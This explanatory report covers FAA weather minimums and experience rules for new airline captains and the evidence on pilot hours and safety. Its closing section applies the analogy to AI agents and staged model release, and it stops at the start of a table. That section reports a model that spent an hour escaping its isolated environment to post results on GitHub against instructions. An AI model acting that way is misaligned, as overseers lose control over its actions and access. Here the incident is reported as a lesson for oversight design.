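| Same visibility as runway visual range | 2,400 feet | 5,000 feet |

The new captain's height and visibility limits match each other, as the ordinary limits do, because an aircraft on the normal slope is about nine-tenths of a mile from the runway at 300 feet. A jet descending at 700 feet a minute takes about nine seconds to lose the extra 100 feet, so the new captain has roughly nine more seconds between deciding to land and touching down, in which to notice that the aircraft is drifting off the centreline or getting slow.

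Normally, only hours as pilot in command of that aircraft type on Part 121 flights count. A first officer with 5,000 hours on the Boeing 737 starts from zero when promoted to captain, as does a veteran 737 captain who moves to the Airbus A320.

The limit depends on who is in command, regardless of which pilot is flying. A new captain can't avoid it by giving the landing to a first officer who has flown the aircraft for ten years. The first officer might fly the approach better, but the captain still has to decide whether to continue, and has to take over if the first officer gets it wrong.

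### Two captains at three-quarters of a mile

Suppose an experienced captain and a new captain are flying identical aircraft to an airport that has a standard precision approach and reports a visibility of three-quarters of a mile. The experienced captain may fly the approach and land if the crew see the runway in time. The new captain is not allowed to begin the last part of the approach, so that flight has to wait for the weather to improve, usually by circling while the fuel lasts, or divert to another airport.

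The extra 100 feet matters on other days. If the visibility is one mile and the cloud base is at 250 feet, both captains may start the approach. The experienced captain comes out of the cloud at 250 feet, sees the runway and lands. The new captain is still in cloud at 300 feet and must climb away.

Weather reports can also change during the descent. Airline rules have long let a crew continue if a worse report arrives after they have started the last part of the approach. The FAA's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 40* (1961) contains an early version of this rule. A new captain who hears that visibility has dropped from a mile to three-quarters of a mile may therefore continue down to 300 feet, but may land only if the crew find that visibility is still a mile.

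In 1961, the extra 100 feet would usually have stopped a new captain from even beginning an approach under a 250-foot ceiling, because crews could not normally begin one if the reported cloud ceiling or visibility was below the minimum. They could still try if the airport had both a working instrument landing system and a precision radar, which a controller could use to guide the aircraft down, and the pilot used both. Since 1968, the rule has added the 100 feet to the height at which the crew must see the runway, so a new captain can fly the approach down to that height and look for it.

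New captains keep their emergency authority. A new captain who is short of fuel and can't reach an airport where the weather meets the higher minimums could still land below them.

### Alternate airports

An alternate is the airport a flight diverts to if it can't land at its destination. An airport usually needs better weather to serve as an alternate than as a destination, because the crew may arrive there with little fuel and nowhere else to go.

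Under Section 121.652, the additions need not raise a new captain's minimums above the stricter ones that apply when the same airport is used as an alternate. Suppose an airport's ordinary minimums are 700 feet and 1¾ miles, and its alternate minimums are 800 feet and two miles. The additions alone would give 800 feet and 2¼ miles, but the captain may use two miles for visibility. This cap helps mainly at airports where the ordinary minimums are already high, perhaps because of hills or because the approach has no vertical guidance.

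The minimums also can't be lower than 300 feet and one mile, even if the cap would allow it. When the FAA revised the rule, ALPA, the pilots' union, asked it to state this limit explicitly, and the FAA agreed (FAA, 1968, preamble).

### Approaches in the poorest visibility

With special equipment and training, crews can land in worse weather than a standard approach allows. *On Instruments*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, gives a 100-foot ceiling and a quarter-mile of visibility as an example of Category II conditions. Both the aircraft and the pilots need authorisation for such approaches.

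New captains may not use Category II minimums until they complete the required experience. If the rule only added 100 feet and half a mile to the minimums, they could start from the Category II figures and get 200 feet and three-quarters of a mile. They could then descend as low as an experienced captain on an ordinary approach, which would defeat the purpose of the limit. The FAA's 1967 proposal did not address this problem because the agency's regulations did not yet include Category II. ALPA also raised the problem, and the FAA added the ban to the final rule.

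Under the same clause, new captains may not use the "sliding scale", an older allowance that let crews accept lower visibility when the cloud was higher than the minimum. In 1961 it could reduce the required visibility to as little as one mile for some circling approaches, in which the aircraft manoeuvres around the airport to reach the runway. The allowance depends on the pilot using the extra height to make up for seeing less far ahead, which is hard in an unfamiliar aircraft.

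### Why check pilots lost the power to waive the limit

Before 1961, airlines had this limit in their operations specifications, the documents in which the FAA sets out what each airline may do. The figures were the same 100 feet, half a mile and 100 hours, but a new captain could use the ordinary minimums sooner if one of the airline's check pilots certified that he was qualified.

The FAA, then called the Federal Aviation Agency, investigated how airlines used this power. It found that airlines varied widely in how they decided a captain was ready, and that some had cleared captains after "only a small fraction" of the 100 hours. In April 1960 it proposed to put the limit into the regulations and end the waivers.

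The airlines replied that the existing arrangement was basically sound, but most comments supported a regulation. Most also suggested that a check pilot should never be able to reduce the requirement. The new rule took effect in May 1961 for both domestic and international airlines.

The amendment's evidence is that airlines applied the same 100-hour limit very differently. It does not allege favouritism by check pilots or link any accident to an early clearance. Some of the variation may have been reasonable, since captains differ and a good check pilot can tell. But check pilots work for the airline, which benefits when a captain can land in more kinds of weather. An airline with lenient check pilots would have had fewer diversions than a strict competitor.

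Some commenters suggested a compromise in which captains could replace part of the 100 hours with other signs of skill. They proposed:

- previous experience;
- overall proficiency;
- knowledge of the particular airport;
- the number of approaches and landings the captain had made in the new aircraft.

The FAA said these ideas had merit but turned them down. It argued that the factors could become very numerous and would be "difficult to assess in terms of an equivalent number of flight hours." For example, it is hard to say how many hours a captain should get for knowing the mountains around Juneau, or whether a captain with excellent check results should get more credit than one with 15 years on another jet. Each airline would have had to answer such questions for itself, so the variation between airlines would have returned.

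Under a fixed 100-hour limit, a captain who is ready after 40 hours must spend another 60 diverting whenever the weather is below the higher minimums, and passengers miss connections for no gain in safety. A slow learner gets the ordinary minimums at 100 hours without having to show that they can use them. The FAA accepted these errors because an inspector can verify the limit from the captain's flight records.

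Check pilots can still withhold approval after the supervised flights, but since 1961 a new captain has needed more than their approval to use the ordinary weather minimums for landing.

### When landings can replace hours

Seven years later, the FAA accepted one of the substitutes it had rejected. Since July 1968, some captains have been able to replace up to 50 of the 100 hours in command with landings in that aircraft type, at one landing per hour.

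The FAA reported general agreement that captains on short routes gain the desired experience sooner than those on long routes. Landings are also easier to count than "overall proficiency", so this change did not bring back the problem of 1961.

The FAA originally meant to offer the credit to every captain. Several commenters objected that people commanding an airliner for the first time had to learn a new job as well as a new aircraft, and the agency agreed. So only captains who already have at least 100 hours in command of another aircraft type in Part 121 operations can use the credit.

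A captain who has already commanded another type for 100 hours can count each landing on a new type as an hour, so 60 hours and 40 landings add up to 100 and the high minimums end. A first-time captain with the same record has only the 60 hours and must fly 40 more. No more than 50 landings count, so an experienced captain with 45 hours and 80 landings still needs another five hours.

The credit matters much more on short routes. A captain who flies 90-minute trips and makes half the landings reaches the total after 75 hours and 25 landings. On ten-hour flights, it takes about 95 hours.

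Neither hours nor landings measure how much bad weather a captain has flown in. A pilot who becomes a captain in Phoenix in May could finish all 100 hours without making an approach through low cloud, then use the ordinary minimums for the first time on a foggy night in December. Several commenters in 1968 suggested counting instrument approaches instead, which would have been a better measure of experience in bad weather. The FAA answered that its proposal was meant only to reduce the 100 hours, and that a requirement based on the number and kind of landings was beyond its scope.

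If the FAA had counted approaches, a captain based in a dry region might have needed a year to collect enough, and the FAA would have had to decide whether an instrument approach flown in clear weather should count. Still, requiring a few approaches in real cloud, on top of the hours, would have solved the problem of the Phoenix captain.

### Is the limit obsolete?

In 1995, when the FAA introduced the pairing limits and the other rules for inexperienced crews, the Air Transport Association argued that these rules had the same objectives as the high minimums. It called section 121.652 obsolete and wanted the FAA to rescind it if the new rules went ahead. The FAA replied that rescinding it was outside the scope of its proposal and that it considered the requirements necessary, but it gave no evidence for that view.

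The two accidents behind the 1995 rules suggest that the association was wrong about the objectives. Both aircraft crashed on takeoff, and high minimums apply only to landings. The Denver captain would have needed a runway visual range of 5,000 feet to land from a standard approach, but that limit did not apply when his crew took off with 2,000. The LaGuardia captain had already passed the 100-hour mark.

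The pairing rule would not replace the high minimums either, because it allows a brand-new captain to fly with an experienced first officer and sets no weather limit for that crew. If the FAA had rescinded section 121.652, the captain could have landed at the ordinary minimums on the first day of flying without a check pilot.

Critics have a better argument when they point to automation. In 1961, an approach to minimums tested how well a pilot could fly by instruments. Many modern jets can follow the radio beam precisely and even land themselves, so 100 hours of practice at handling the aircraft may add less than they used to. But the captain still has to understand what the automation is doing, and the trainee on Asiana 214 did not understand it.

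### An exemption for airlines

The FAA has since allowed another way around the limit through an exemption for members of the Air Transport Association and other airlines in a similar position, which it renewed in January 2001. Captains in their first 100 hours on a type can fly approaches to the lower minimums set in the exemption if their airline uses "an alternative means approved by the Administrator". The exemption covers both the additions to the minimums and the bar on Category II approaches. Judging by its number, 5549E, the FAA had already renewed or revised it several times.

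The published notice does not describe the alternative means, but they probably included training. The FAA's *AC 120-28D* (1999) gives guidance on Category III approaches, which allow landings in even lower visibility than Category II. Its chapter on training and crew qualification has a heading on credit for "high limit captains".

This kind of exemption differs from the waivers of the 1950s because the FAA approves the method in advance. Under the old system, a single check pilot could decide that an individual captain was good enough. Now an airline has to convince the FAA that its method is an acceptable substitute for the hours, and the FAA can set the same conditions for everyone. The risk is that an exemption renewed often enough becomes the normal rule without the public debate that changing the regulation would require.

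### Planning a flight for a new captain

High minimums also affect whether a flight may leave. A dispatcher may normally release a flight only if reports or forecasts show that the weather at the destination will be at or above the minimums on arrival. Since the minimums depend on the captain, the choice of captain can determine whether a flight is legal.

Forecasts often include a chance of temporarily worse weather. As AOPA's *Exemption 3585* explains, the main forecast may give a visibility of half a mile while a conditional phrase adds a possible drop to a quarter of a mile. Airlines with this exemption may still send the flight if they name two alternates and the forecast visibility at the destination does not fall below half the minimum for the approach the crew expect to use.

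In 2010, the FAA office that oversaw Mesaba Airlines, a regional carrier, asked whether captains on high minimums could use this exemption. Pardo (2010), in *Legal Interpretation of Application of Exemption 3585*, answered that they could not, because the exemption does not mention section 121.652 and the FAA reads exemptions narrowly. An airline that wanted its new captains to use the exemption would have to ask for an amendment.

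Suppose the forecast is for one mile of visibility, with a chance of a temporary drop to half a mile, and the airport has a standard approach. An experienced captain doesn't need the exemption, because the forecast never goes below the half-mile minimum. A new captain needs a full mile, so the flight can't leave because of the possible drop, even though half a mile is half of the captain's minimum. The airline must delay the flight, find another captain or wait for a better forecast.

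Honest mistakes are easy to make. Approach charts show the ordinary minimums, and the new captain has to remember to add to them, often after years of using the printed numbers as a first officer. The dispatcher must also know how many hours the captain has. An airline can reduce the risk by marking the captain's status on the flight paperwork, so that the first officer can also catch an error.

Pilots can report such mistakes confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its database can't show how often new captains land below their minimums, because reporting is voluntary and some captains may never realise they did so.

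### Rules for smaller operators

Captains outside the airlines face similar limits. The table compares Part 121 with the rules for large aircraft whose operators do not offer flights to the general public (in a section also called *Landing weather minimums*), charter and commuter flights (the eCFR's *IFR*), and aircraft with shared owners (the federal text reproduced by Angle of Attack). All four sets of rules add 100 feet and half a mile to the landing minimums until the captain has 100 hours in command of the type.

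| Operation | Aircraft covered | Flying that counts toward the 100 hours | Floor of 300 feet and one mile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines (Part 121) | All aeroplanes | Airline flying under Part 121, with one exception | Yes |
| Large private aircraft (Part 125) | All aeroplanes | Any flying in command of the type | Yes |
| Charter and commuter (Part 135) | Turbine-powered aeroplanes | Any flying in command of the type | No |
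| Shared ownership (Part 91, subpart K) | Turbine-powered aircraft | Any flying in command of the type | No |

The biggest difference is which hours count. A pilot who has commanded a business jet for 100 hours on private trips can start flying charter passengers in the same type at the ordinary minimums. At an airline, that pilot would have to start counting again from zero, because the airline requires experience of its kind of operations as well as of the aircraft. The exception is companies that operate large aircraft under Part 135, whose captains may count private flying for the same company, such as repositioning flights, for up to half of the airline requirement.

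The charter rule also doesn't let landings replace hours. A charter captain gets no benefit from making many short flights, but can make up the time with private flying.

### How Europe limits new captains

The European Union's air operations regulation has no general equivalent of the extra 100 feet and half a mile. Airlines must consider the crew's competence and experience when they set their landing minimums, and they may impose stricter limits on new captains in their manuals. Unless an airline does so, a new European captain could fly an ordinary approach to the same minimums as a colleague with 20 years in command.

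The 2012 version of European guidance was more specific about the poorest visibility. Captains new to a type needed 50 hours or 20 flights on it before starting Category II or III operations, and supervised flying counted. They then generally had to add 100 metres (about 330 feet) to the required runway visual range until they reached 100 hours or 40 flights. Captains who had already qualified for such approaches with another EU airline could have this addition reduced or waived.

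For Category II, the extra 100 metres applied only if the pilot was going to land by hand or follow guidance on a head-up display, which projects flight information in front of the windscreen, and not if the landing was automatic. Unless an exemption applies, the American rule bars a captain with 60 hours in command from Category II even if the autopilot will make the landing. A European captain with the same hours could have flown that approach with no addition.

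## Does requiring experience make airline flying safer?

Airline experience rules depend on three claims: that pilots become safer as they gain experience, that flight hours measure experience well, and that thresholds such as 100 or 1,500 hours are set at the right level. There is reasonable evidence that experience lowers risk. Flight hours measure experience only roughly, because much depends on how a pilot spent them. Almost no evidence supports the particular thresholds.

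### Crash rates and flight hours

The clearest result comes from smaller operators. *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement* (Qiang, Rebok and colleagues, 2003) followed 3,306 commuter and air taxi pilots who were 45 to 54 years old in 1987. By 1997 they had flown 12.9 million hours and had 66 crashes, or 5.1 per million hours. After adjustment for age, pilots who began the period with 5,000 to 9,999 hours had a 57 percent lower risk of crashing than pilots with fewer. Experience beyond 10,000 hours did not lower the risk further.

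The estimate is based on only 66 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 79 percent. The less experienced group also included everyone below 5,000 hours, so the result doesn't show whether a minimum of 1,500 hours is better than a minimum of 500. A pilot who has only 3,000 hours at age 50 has probably had an unusual career, which may affect the risk in other ways.

Todd and Thomas (2013) point out in *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* that commuter and air taxi flying had a fatal crash rate 10 to 45 times that of the major airlines. Their review of earlier research includes one study of airline pilots (McFadden, 1996), which found fewer pilot-error accidents as total hours increased.

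Auditors at the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2011) looked for the same pattern in 322 accidents on scheduled Part 121 passenger flights from 2000 to 2009, but could not find a direct relationship. The pilots ranged from a regional first officer with 325 hours to a major-airline captain with 38,578. Fewer accidents involved pilots with many hours on the aircraft type, but the auditors warned that they had no control group. Every pilot with 10,000 hours on the Boeing 737 once had 500, but many change aircraft or retire before they reach 10,000, so accidents would cluster at the low end even if experience made no difference.

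For another part of the audit, on pay, the office had collected the flight hours of working pilots at four airlines. It did not use these hours as a comparison, but the averages are suggestive.

| Position | Pilots in accidents, 2000–2009 | Sample of working pilots, about 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain, major airline | 12,980 hours | 13,870 hours |
| First officer, major airline | 7,361 hours | 8,727 hours |
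| Captain, regional airline | 6,408 hours | 12,456 hours |
| First officer, regional airline | 3,021 hours | 4,584 hours |

The pilots in accidents had less experience in every position, and the regional captains had only about half as much. This is consistent with experience protecting pilots. But the four airlines volunteered their data and may not be typical. Regional pilots may also have been unusually experienced in 2009, because the recession had slowed hiring and promotion.

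### New first officers and new crews

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the board had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Of the 32 first officers whose length of service was known, 17 were in their first year in that job at the airline.

But airlines were growing quickly, and many first officers on uneventful flights were new too. For comparison, the board obtained the hours of 1,649 first officers who were flying for four airlines on a randomly chosen day in 1993. The first officers in the accidents had less experience on their aircraft than those at one major airline, but about as much as those at another. The board concluded that it could not say whether the first officers in the accidents were unusually inexperienced.

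The board found a stronger pattern in how long the two pilots had flown together. In 7 of the 16 accidents with usable records, or 44 percent, the captain and first officer were on their first flight as a crew. At the four comparison airlines, the board estimated that only 3 to 11 percent of flights had a newly formed crew. In 11 of 15 accidents, the pilots were on their first day flying together.

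This information was missing for more than half the accidents, which could have distorted the result. But even if every crew with missing records had flown together before, 7 of the 37 crews would still have been flying together for the first time. That is 19 percent, well above the highest estimate for ordinary flights. The first-day figure is less robust, because on the same assumption it falls to 30 percent, about the same as the estimate for the small passenger airline.

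The board also cited a 1986 NASA simulator experiment in which crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who had not. The pairing rule counts each pilot's hours on the aircraft type, so two experienced pilots who have never flown together can satisfy it.

Another of the board's findings is relevant to the limits for new first officers. The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains fly only about half of all flights. The board excluded 22 accidents in which bad weather, an error while taxiing or a late takeover might explain why the captain had the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15.

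In many of these accidents, the captain made a poor decision, such as continuing an unstable approach, and the first officer did not challenge it. The NTSB suggested two reasons in a letter to the FAA. Captains in another NASA simulator test took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were also flying the aircraft, and a first officer may find it hard to decide when to object if the captain's mistake is a failure to act.

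Section 121.438 requires the captain to fly in the most difficult conditions while the new first officer monitors. Most of these crews crashed with the roles divided this way, though the board drew no conclusion from that alone. The restriction may still be right, because a clumsy landing in a crosswind leaves little time for anyone to correct it, but it doesn't address the risk that a new first officer will be slow to speak up.

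### Watching pilots at work

Accidents are a poor source of data on ordinary competence, so some researchers have compared pilots directly. In *Flight hours and flight crew performance in commercial aviation* (Todd and Thomas, 2012), trained observers assessed crews on 287 normal flights, which were short-haul jet services at one Australian airline, according to Flight Safety Foundation. First officers with fewer than 1,500 hours did not differ significantly from the others on technical measures. But they kept the autopilot on until a lower altitude, which suggests less confidence in flying by hand and gives them less practice at it.

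Very little on a normal flight tests a pilot's limits, so the same researchers' 2013 report for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau added simulator checks with engine failures and other emergencies. It compared cadets, whom an airline trains from the beginning, with pilots who had already flown elsewhere, at three airlines. At one airline, the cadets had an average of 246 flying hours when they joined, and the experienced recruits had 3,826.

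All the pilots passed their simulator checks. The differences were in how many exceeded the required standard, as these examples from Todd and Thomas show.

| Groups compared | Skill | Less experienced pilots above standard | More experienced pilots above standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline A: cadets and experienced recruits | Instrument landing approach | 69% | 91% |
| Airline A: cadets and experienced recruits | Assertiveness | 78% | 95% |
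| Airline B: under and over 1,500 hours | Aircraft handling | 16% | 69% |
| Airline B: under and over 1,500 hours | Procedures | 11% | 55% |
| Airline C: cadets and experienced recruits | Leadership and management | 45% | 74% |

The researchers concluded that cadets and low-hour pilots were no less competent than their colleagues. That is true if competence means passing, but it understates the differences in the table. A pilot who barely meets the standard in a scheduled simulator session has less skill to spare on a difficult flight.

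There are also reasons to discount the gaps. The low-hour group at Airline B had only 19 pilots. Examiners may also mark a junior pilot more harshly than a senior one for the same performance, and at Airline B the low-hour pilots seemed to get no marks above 3 out of 5.

Airline B also supplied simulator check results from five years after its pilots had joined. By then its former cadets had almost 4,000 hours, most of them presumably flown at the airline, and their results were close to those of colleagues who had joined with far more experience. The former cadets scored lower only on crew cooperation, and that difference could have been due to chance. Flying for an airline therefore seems to make up for having few hours before joining, which supports having new pilots learn on the job under supervision more than it supports requiring more experience before they join.

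### What the FAA expected from the 1,500-hour rule

The best-known test of these ideas is the requirement that US first officers hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 flight hours. The FAA estimated that its 2013 rule could have prevented 31 accidents at Part 121 airlines and 27 on charter and commuter flights in the ten fiscal years to 2010. Those accidents killed 99 people.

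The estimate covers the whole package, including the new course before the exam and the type rating for first officers. When the FAA separated what Congress had ordered from what the agency had added, the results were very different.

| Part of the package | Cost | Accident benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Airline transport pilot certificate for first officers | $6.37 billion | None identifiable |
| Lower hour requirements for military pilots and aviation graduates | Saves $2.31 billion | No separate figure |
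| Pre-exam course and type rating | $313 million | $577 million |

The agency that wrote the rule could not identify any accident that the 1,500 hours themselves would have prevented. The hours may still make flying safer. An investigator can see that a crew had never practised recovering from a stall, and a course that teaches this is an obvious remedy. It is much harder to tell from wreckage and recordings whether another thousand hours would have changed a pilot's reaction.

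### Families, unions and regional airlines

Families of the people killed on Colgan 3407 campaigned for the law. Critics objected that both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, 3,379 for the captain and 2,244 for the first officer. Scott Maurer, whose daughter died in the crash, replied that the airline had hired the captain with only 618 hours, as Baldwin (2012) reports in *More Experience Required*. Under the new rule, the captain would have needed more experience before the airline could hire him.

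That is a fair point about hiring but a weak argument about the crash. The captain flew more than 2,700 hours after Colgan hired him and still pulled back on the control column when the stall warning went off. Another 900 hours in small aircraft before he was hired might not have changed that. Maurer also wanted training in bad weather, which the new course provides. He opposed the lower hours requirement for university graduates because he did not want simulators to replace flying in cloud and ice.

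Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River in 2009, called the old minimum of 250 hours "ludicrously, insanely, stupidly low" and thought even 1,500 was too few. He said they had no time to discuss what to do in the 208 seconds available, and the first officer, Jeff Skiles, knew without being told when to stop trying to restart the engines and start calling out speed and height.

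Skiles had more than 15,000 hours, but only 37 of them were on the A320. The example supports Sullenberger's view that general experience matters, and is evidence against using hours on a particular aircraft type as the main measure. It doesn't help much in choosing between 1,000 and 1,500 hours.

ALPA supported the rule but agreed with part of the critics' argument. Sean Cassidy, then ALPA's first vice president, told Baldwin there was "not a direct correlation between hours and safety" and that how pilots accumulated the hours mattered. Cassidy still expected a higher minimum to help, because pilots become more aware of what is happening around them as they gain flying experience.

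William Voss, then head of Flight Safety Foundation, told a Senate subcommittee that the rule put too much emphasis on hours. He cited the Air Florida crew who crashed in Washington in 1982. The pilots had 8,300 and 3,500 hours but lacked critical knowledge about cold weather and de-icing. John Cox, a safety consultant and retired airline captain, thought 800 to 1,000 hours would be enough for a first officer with better training, including practice at recovering from upsets in a real aircraft.

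Regional airlines have the most to lose from the rule because they hire most of the beginners. Their association argues in a press release (AviationPros, *New Independent Population Study by Aviation Accreditation Board International*) that pilots with high hours have often done unstructured flying and do worse in airline training than pilots with fewer hours. The airlines also blame the rule for a shortage of pilots, while ALPA, a pilots' union, has blamed low pay. Both sides have money at stake, because a higher entry requirement makes qualified pilots scarcer, which strengthens the union's position in pay talks.

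### Do pilots with more hours do worse in training?

The regional airlines rely on four surveys called the Pilot Source Studies. *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) summarises all four. Each survey used airline records to see which new first officers completed their training and which needed extra sessions.

| Study | Pilots | Regional airlines | When hired | Results by total hours |
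|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,187 | 6 | 2005–2009 | Best with 501–1,000 |
| 2012 | 4,024 | 7 | 2005–2011 | Better with 1,001–1,500; more extra training with 501–1,000 |
| 2015 | 6,734 | 19 | 2013–2015 | Better with 1,500 or fewer |
| 2018 | 9,776 | 5 | 2015–2018 | Better with 1,500 or fewer |

The two studies from before the law contradict each other about pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours. In *The 2012 Pilot Source Study (Phase III)*, Smith, Herchko and colleagues (2013) called their results on total hours inconclusive.

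The two later studies agree, but the law had changed who could be in the low-hour group. From August 2013, an airline could hire a first officer with fewer than 1,500 hours only if the pilot had trained in the military or held an aviation degree. The studies therefore largely compare kinds of training. One of the researchers gives much the same explanation in the Regional Airline Association's *Mind the Gap*, saying that pilots with fewer hours have often had more structured training.

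Having studied recently also seems to help. In 2018, pilots who had graduated in the five years before they were hired were among the most successful. Many pilots with several thousand hours were probably changing careers or returning to flying after a break, and their problem may have been a lack of recent practice rather than too much experience.

*Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared pilots hired before and after the law. It found that a good educational background generally made less difference to training results among those hired after it, and attributed this to the gap the law had created between earning a licence and starting at an airline. The FAA gives pilots only 120 days to consolidate a new type rating because it fears that unused skills will fade. Yet the 1,500-hour rule can keep new commercial pilots out of airline training for a year or more.

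These studies cover training, and the researchers did not predict how the pilots would perform on later airline flights. The pilots reported their own flight hours, sometimes as estimates. The organisation behind the 2018 study also accredits university aviation courses, and graduates of those courses did well in the study. These limitations don't make the results wrong, but a pilot who needs an extra simulator session is not necessarily more dangerous a year later.

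### The European comparison and the rule today

European airlines have long hired cadets with around 200 hours to fly jets beside experienced captains. Major airlines in Europe and the United States have very few fatal accidents. If a first officer with 200 hours were a serious danger in any airline system, some sign of it should have appeared by now.

But Europe's cadets usually go through selection and a continuous course aimed at airline work. An American airline that hired pilots with 250 hours from any flying school could get pilots who had done neither. The comparison shows that airlines can operate safely with low-hour first officers, but not that the United States could safely drop its requirement without changing anything else.

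The American accident record also does not show whether requiring experience makes flying safer. After the Colgan crash in February 2009, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another disaster on that scale, until a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. The 1,500-hour requirement, which supporters can credit for the long gap, took effect only in August 2013, almost four and a half years after the Colgan crash. Over the same 16-year period, airlines also adopted new limits on duty hours, better stall training and type ratings for all first officers.

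In 2022 the FAA refused a request from Republic Airways, a regional airline, to hire graduates of its training programme at 750 hours, the minimum for military pilots. Congress left the 1,500-hour requirement unchanged when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024. The requirement remains in force in late 2026, with the same exceptions for military pilots and aviation graduates.

### Hours or demonstrated skill?

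Airlines would have difficulty relying on tests instead of hours, partly because tests are a rough measure too. When every pilot passes, as in the Australian simulator checks, airlines can't use the results to tell which pilots will cope with an unusual emergency.

Failed tests are more informative, though less than one might expect. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the Colgan captain had failed four tests for FAA certificates, more than any other pilot in the decade's ten major accidents. In the NTSB's 1994 study, 7 of 15 captains and 5 of 15 first officers had previously failed an airline exam or check.

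About 55 percent of the new regional pilots in the 2018 survey whose records covered the question reported at least one failed FAA test, according to Smith and colleagues. The tests differ, so this figure is not directly comparable with the proportions above, but an airline that rejected everyone with a single failure would reject a large share of its applicants. Pilots with fewer failures tended to do better in training, which is a reason to look at the whole record.

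Counting recent hours or hours in command might also work better than counting total hours. Todd and Thomas cite a 2006 experiment on in-flight decisions in which pilots who had flown more in the previous 90 days were more likely to choose the best option. Hours in command were also a better guide than total hours. Judging by recent flying, USAir should have given more weight to the LaGuardia first officer's 39 days without flying than to his 3,287 total hours.

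The later steps in an airline career already require more specific experience, such as hours flown on a particular aircraft type. The 1,500-hour rule is the crudest of the American requirements because most of the hours can come from almost any kind of flying.

### Has anyone tested the 100-hour limits?

None of these studies isolates the effect of high experience minimums or the pairing rule. The NTSB's finding about new crews is the most relevant to the pairing rule, but it concerns pilots who do not know each other, rather than pilots who do not know the aircraft. The Australian observers saw small differences in non-technical skills depending on who was flying with whom, which is weak evidence that the combination of pilots matters but does not test the 75-hour threshold.

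Accident statistics probably can't show whether requiring experience makes airline flying safer. Suppose one airline flight in 20 had a crew that the pairing rule would forbid, and such crews were twice as likely to crash. In a decade with ten major accidents, they would account for about one on average, compared with half an accident if they were no more dangerous than other crews. Ten accidents are too few to distinguish between the two cases.

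Pilots with more hours also differ from newcomers in other ways that affect safety. Some of the weakest pilots have already left. Senior pilots can choose better schedules and may avoid tiring night flights, and they tend to fly larger aircraft for airlines with more resources. In a simple comparison, the effects of all these advantages would look like effects of experience.

Recorded flight data would be more useful, because unstable approaches and late corrections are far more common than crashes. Researchers could compare captains just before and just after they reach 100 hours in command, when their skills should be almost the same. But high minimums keep captains below 100 hours out of the worst weather, so there is no data on how they would have handled it.

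Airlines that use the FAA's exemption from high minimums could fill that gap by comparing their new captains with experienced captains at the same airline. If the new captains flew low-visibility approaches as accurately and abandoned bad approaches as readily, there would be good reason to let more airlines replace the hours with training.

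## What limits would a new AI agent start under?

A new captain commands passenger flights without a supervisor, and the higher weather minimums for new captains restrict them only when the weather is poor. A company could similarly let a new AI agent do routine work alone, but require it to ask a person before taking riskier actions and block its access to a few systems. The company would decide which actions were risky based on conditions such as whether anyone could undo a mistake and how many people it would affect.

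AI companies already do some of this by isolating new models, releasing them in stages and building permission settings into coding agents. They seem to have done less to set stricter limits based solely on an agent being new to a job.

### Approval for one kind of task

A Boeing 737 type rating lets a pilot fly that aircraft but not an Airbus A320. For an agent, the equivalent would be approval for one kind of task in one environment. A company might approve an agent to fix bugs in its website, for example, but not to manage the servers that run it.

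Success rates vary enough between tasks to justify this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. They also did worse on longer tasks. In October, they finished 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight.

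Both figures at least doubled between March and October, though OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed the tasks they assigned to agents. An approval based on the March figures might have been too strict by October.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm the failures do. Faulty serving code may do none if automatic tests reject it. An agent that misses a problem in a training run can fail without anyone noticing, and with a 79 percent success rate, it fails about one such job in five. A company might therefore reasonably approve an agent to write serving code, even though it fails at that more often, and keep a person involved when it checks training runs.

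### How OpenAI releases a model in stages

OpenAI's published approvals are broader than a type rating because each one moves a whole model to the next stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. The table follows a detailed account by a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

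| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, outside isolation | The model's own training to behave as intended, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers' work | The same training and filters, and investigations after the fact |

When OpenAI's staff start using a model, it gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before that step, the company tests how the model behaves by replaying records of past work in Codex, its coding agent. An airline-style system would also grant access to the internet, the messages and the infrastructure one at a time.

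Having staff use a model serves some of the same purpose as supervised line flying, because it exposes the model to situations that the tests left out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited group of employees a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

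In one of those failures, the model had conflicting instructions. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but under the public rules of the benchmark it was working on, entrants were supposed to post theirs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI reported that the model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had tended to stop at such limits.

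Companies also differ on how much outside testing should come before staff use. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, the answers included running outside safety tests before broad internal use, running only some of them before it, and running them afterwards.

### What would play the part of weather?

Pilots judge landing weather mainly by two numbers, visibility and height. An agent works under more varied conditions, but a company could start with four that it can measure fairly well.

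| Condition | What to measure | Where the reading comes from |
|---|---|---|
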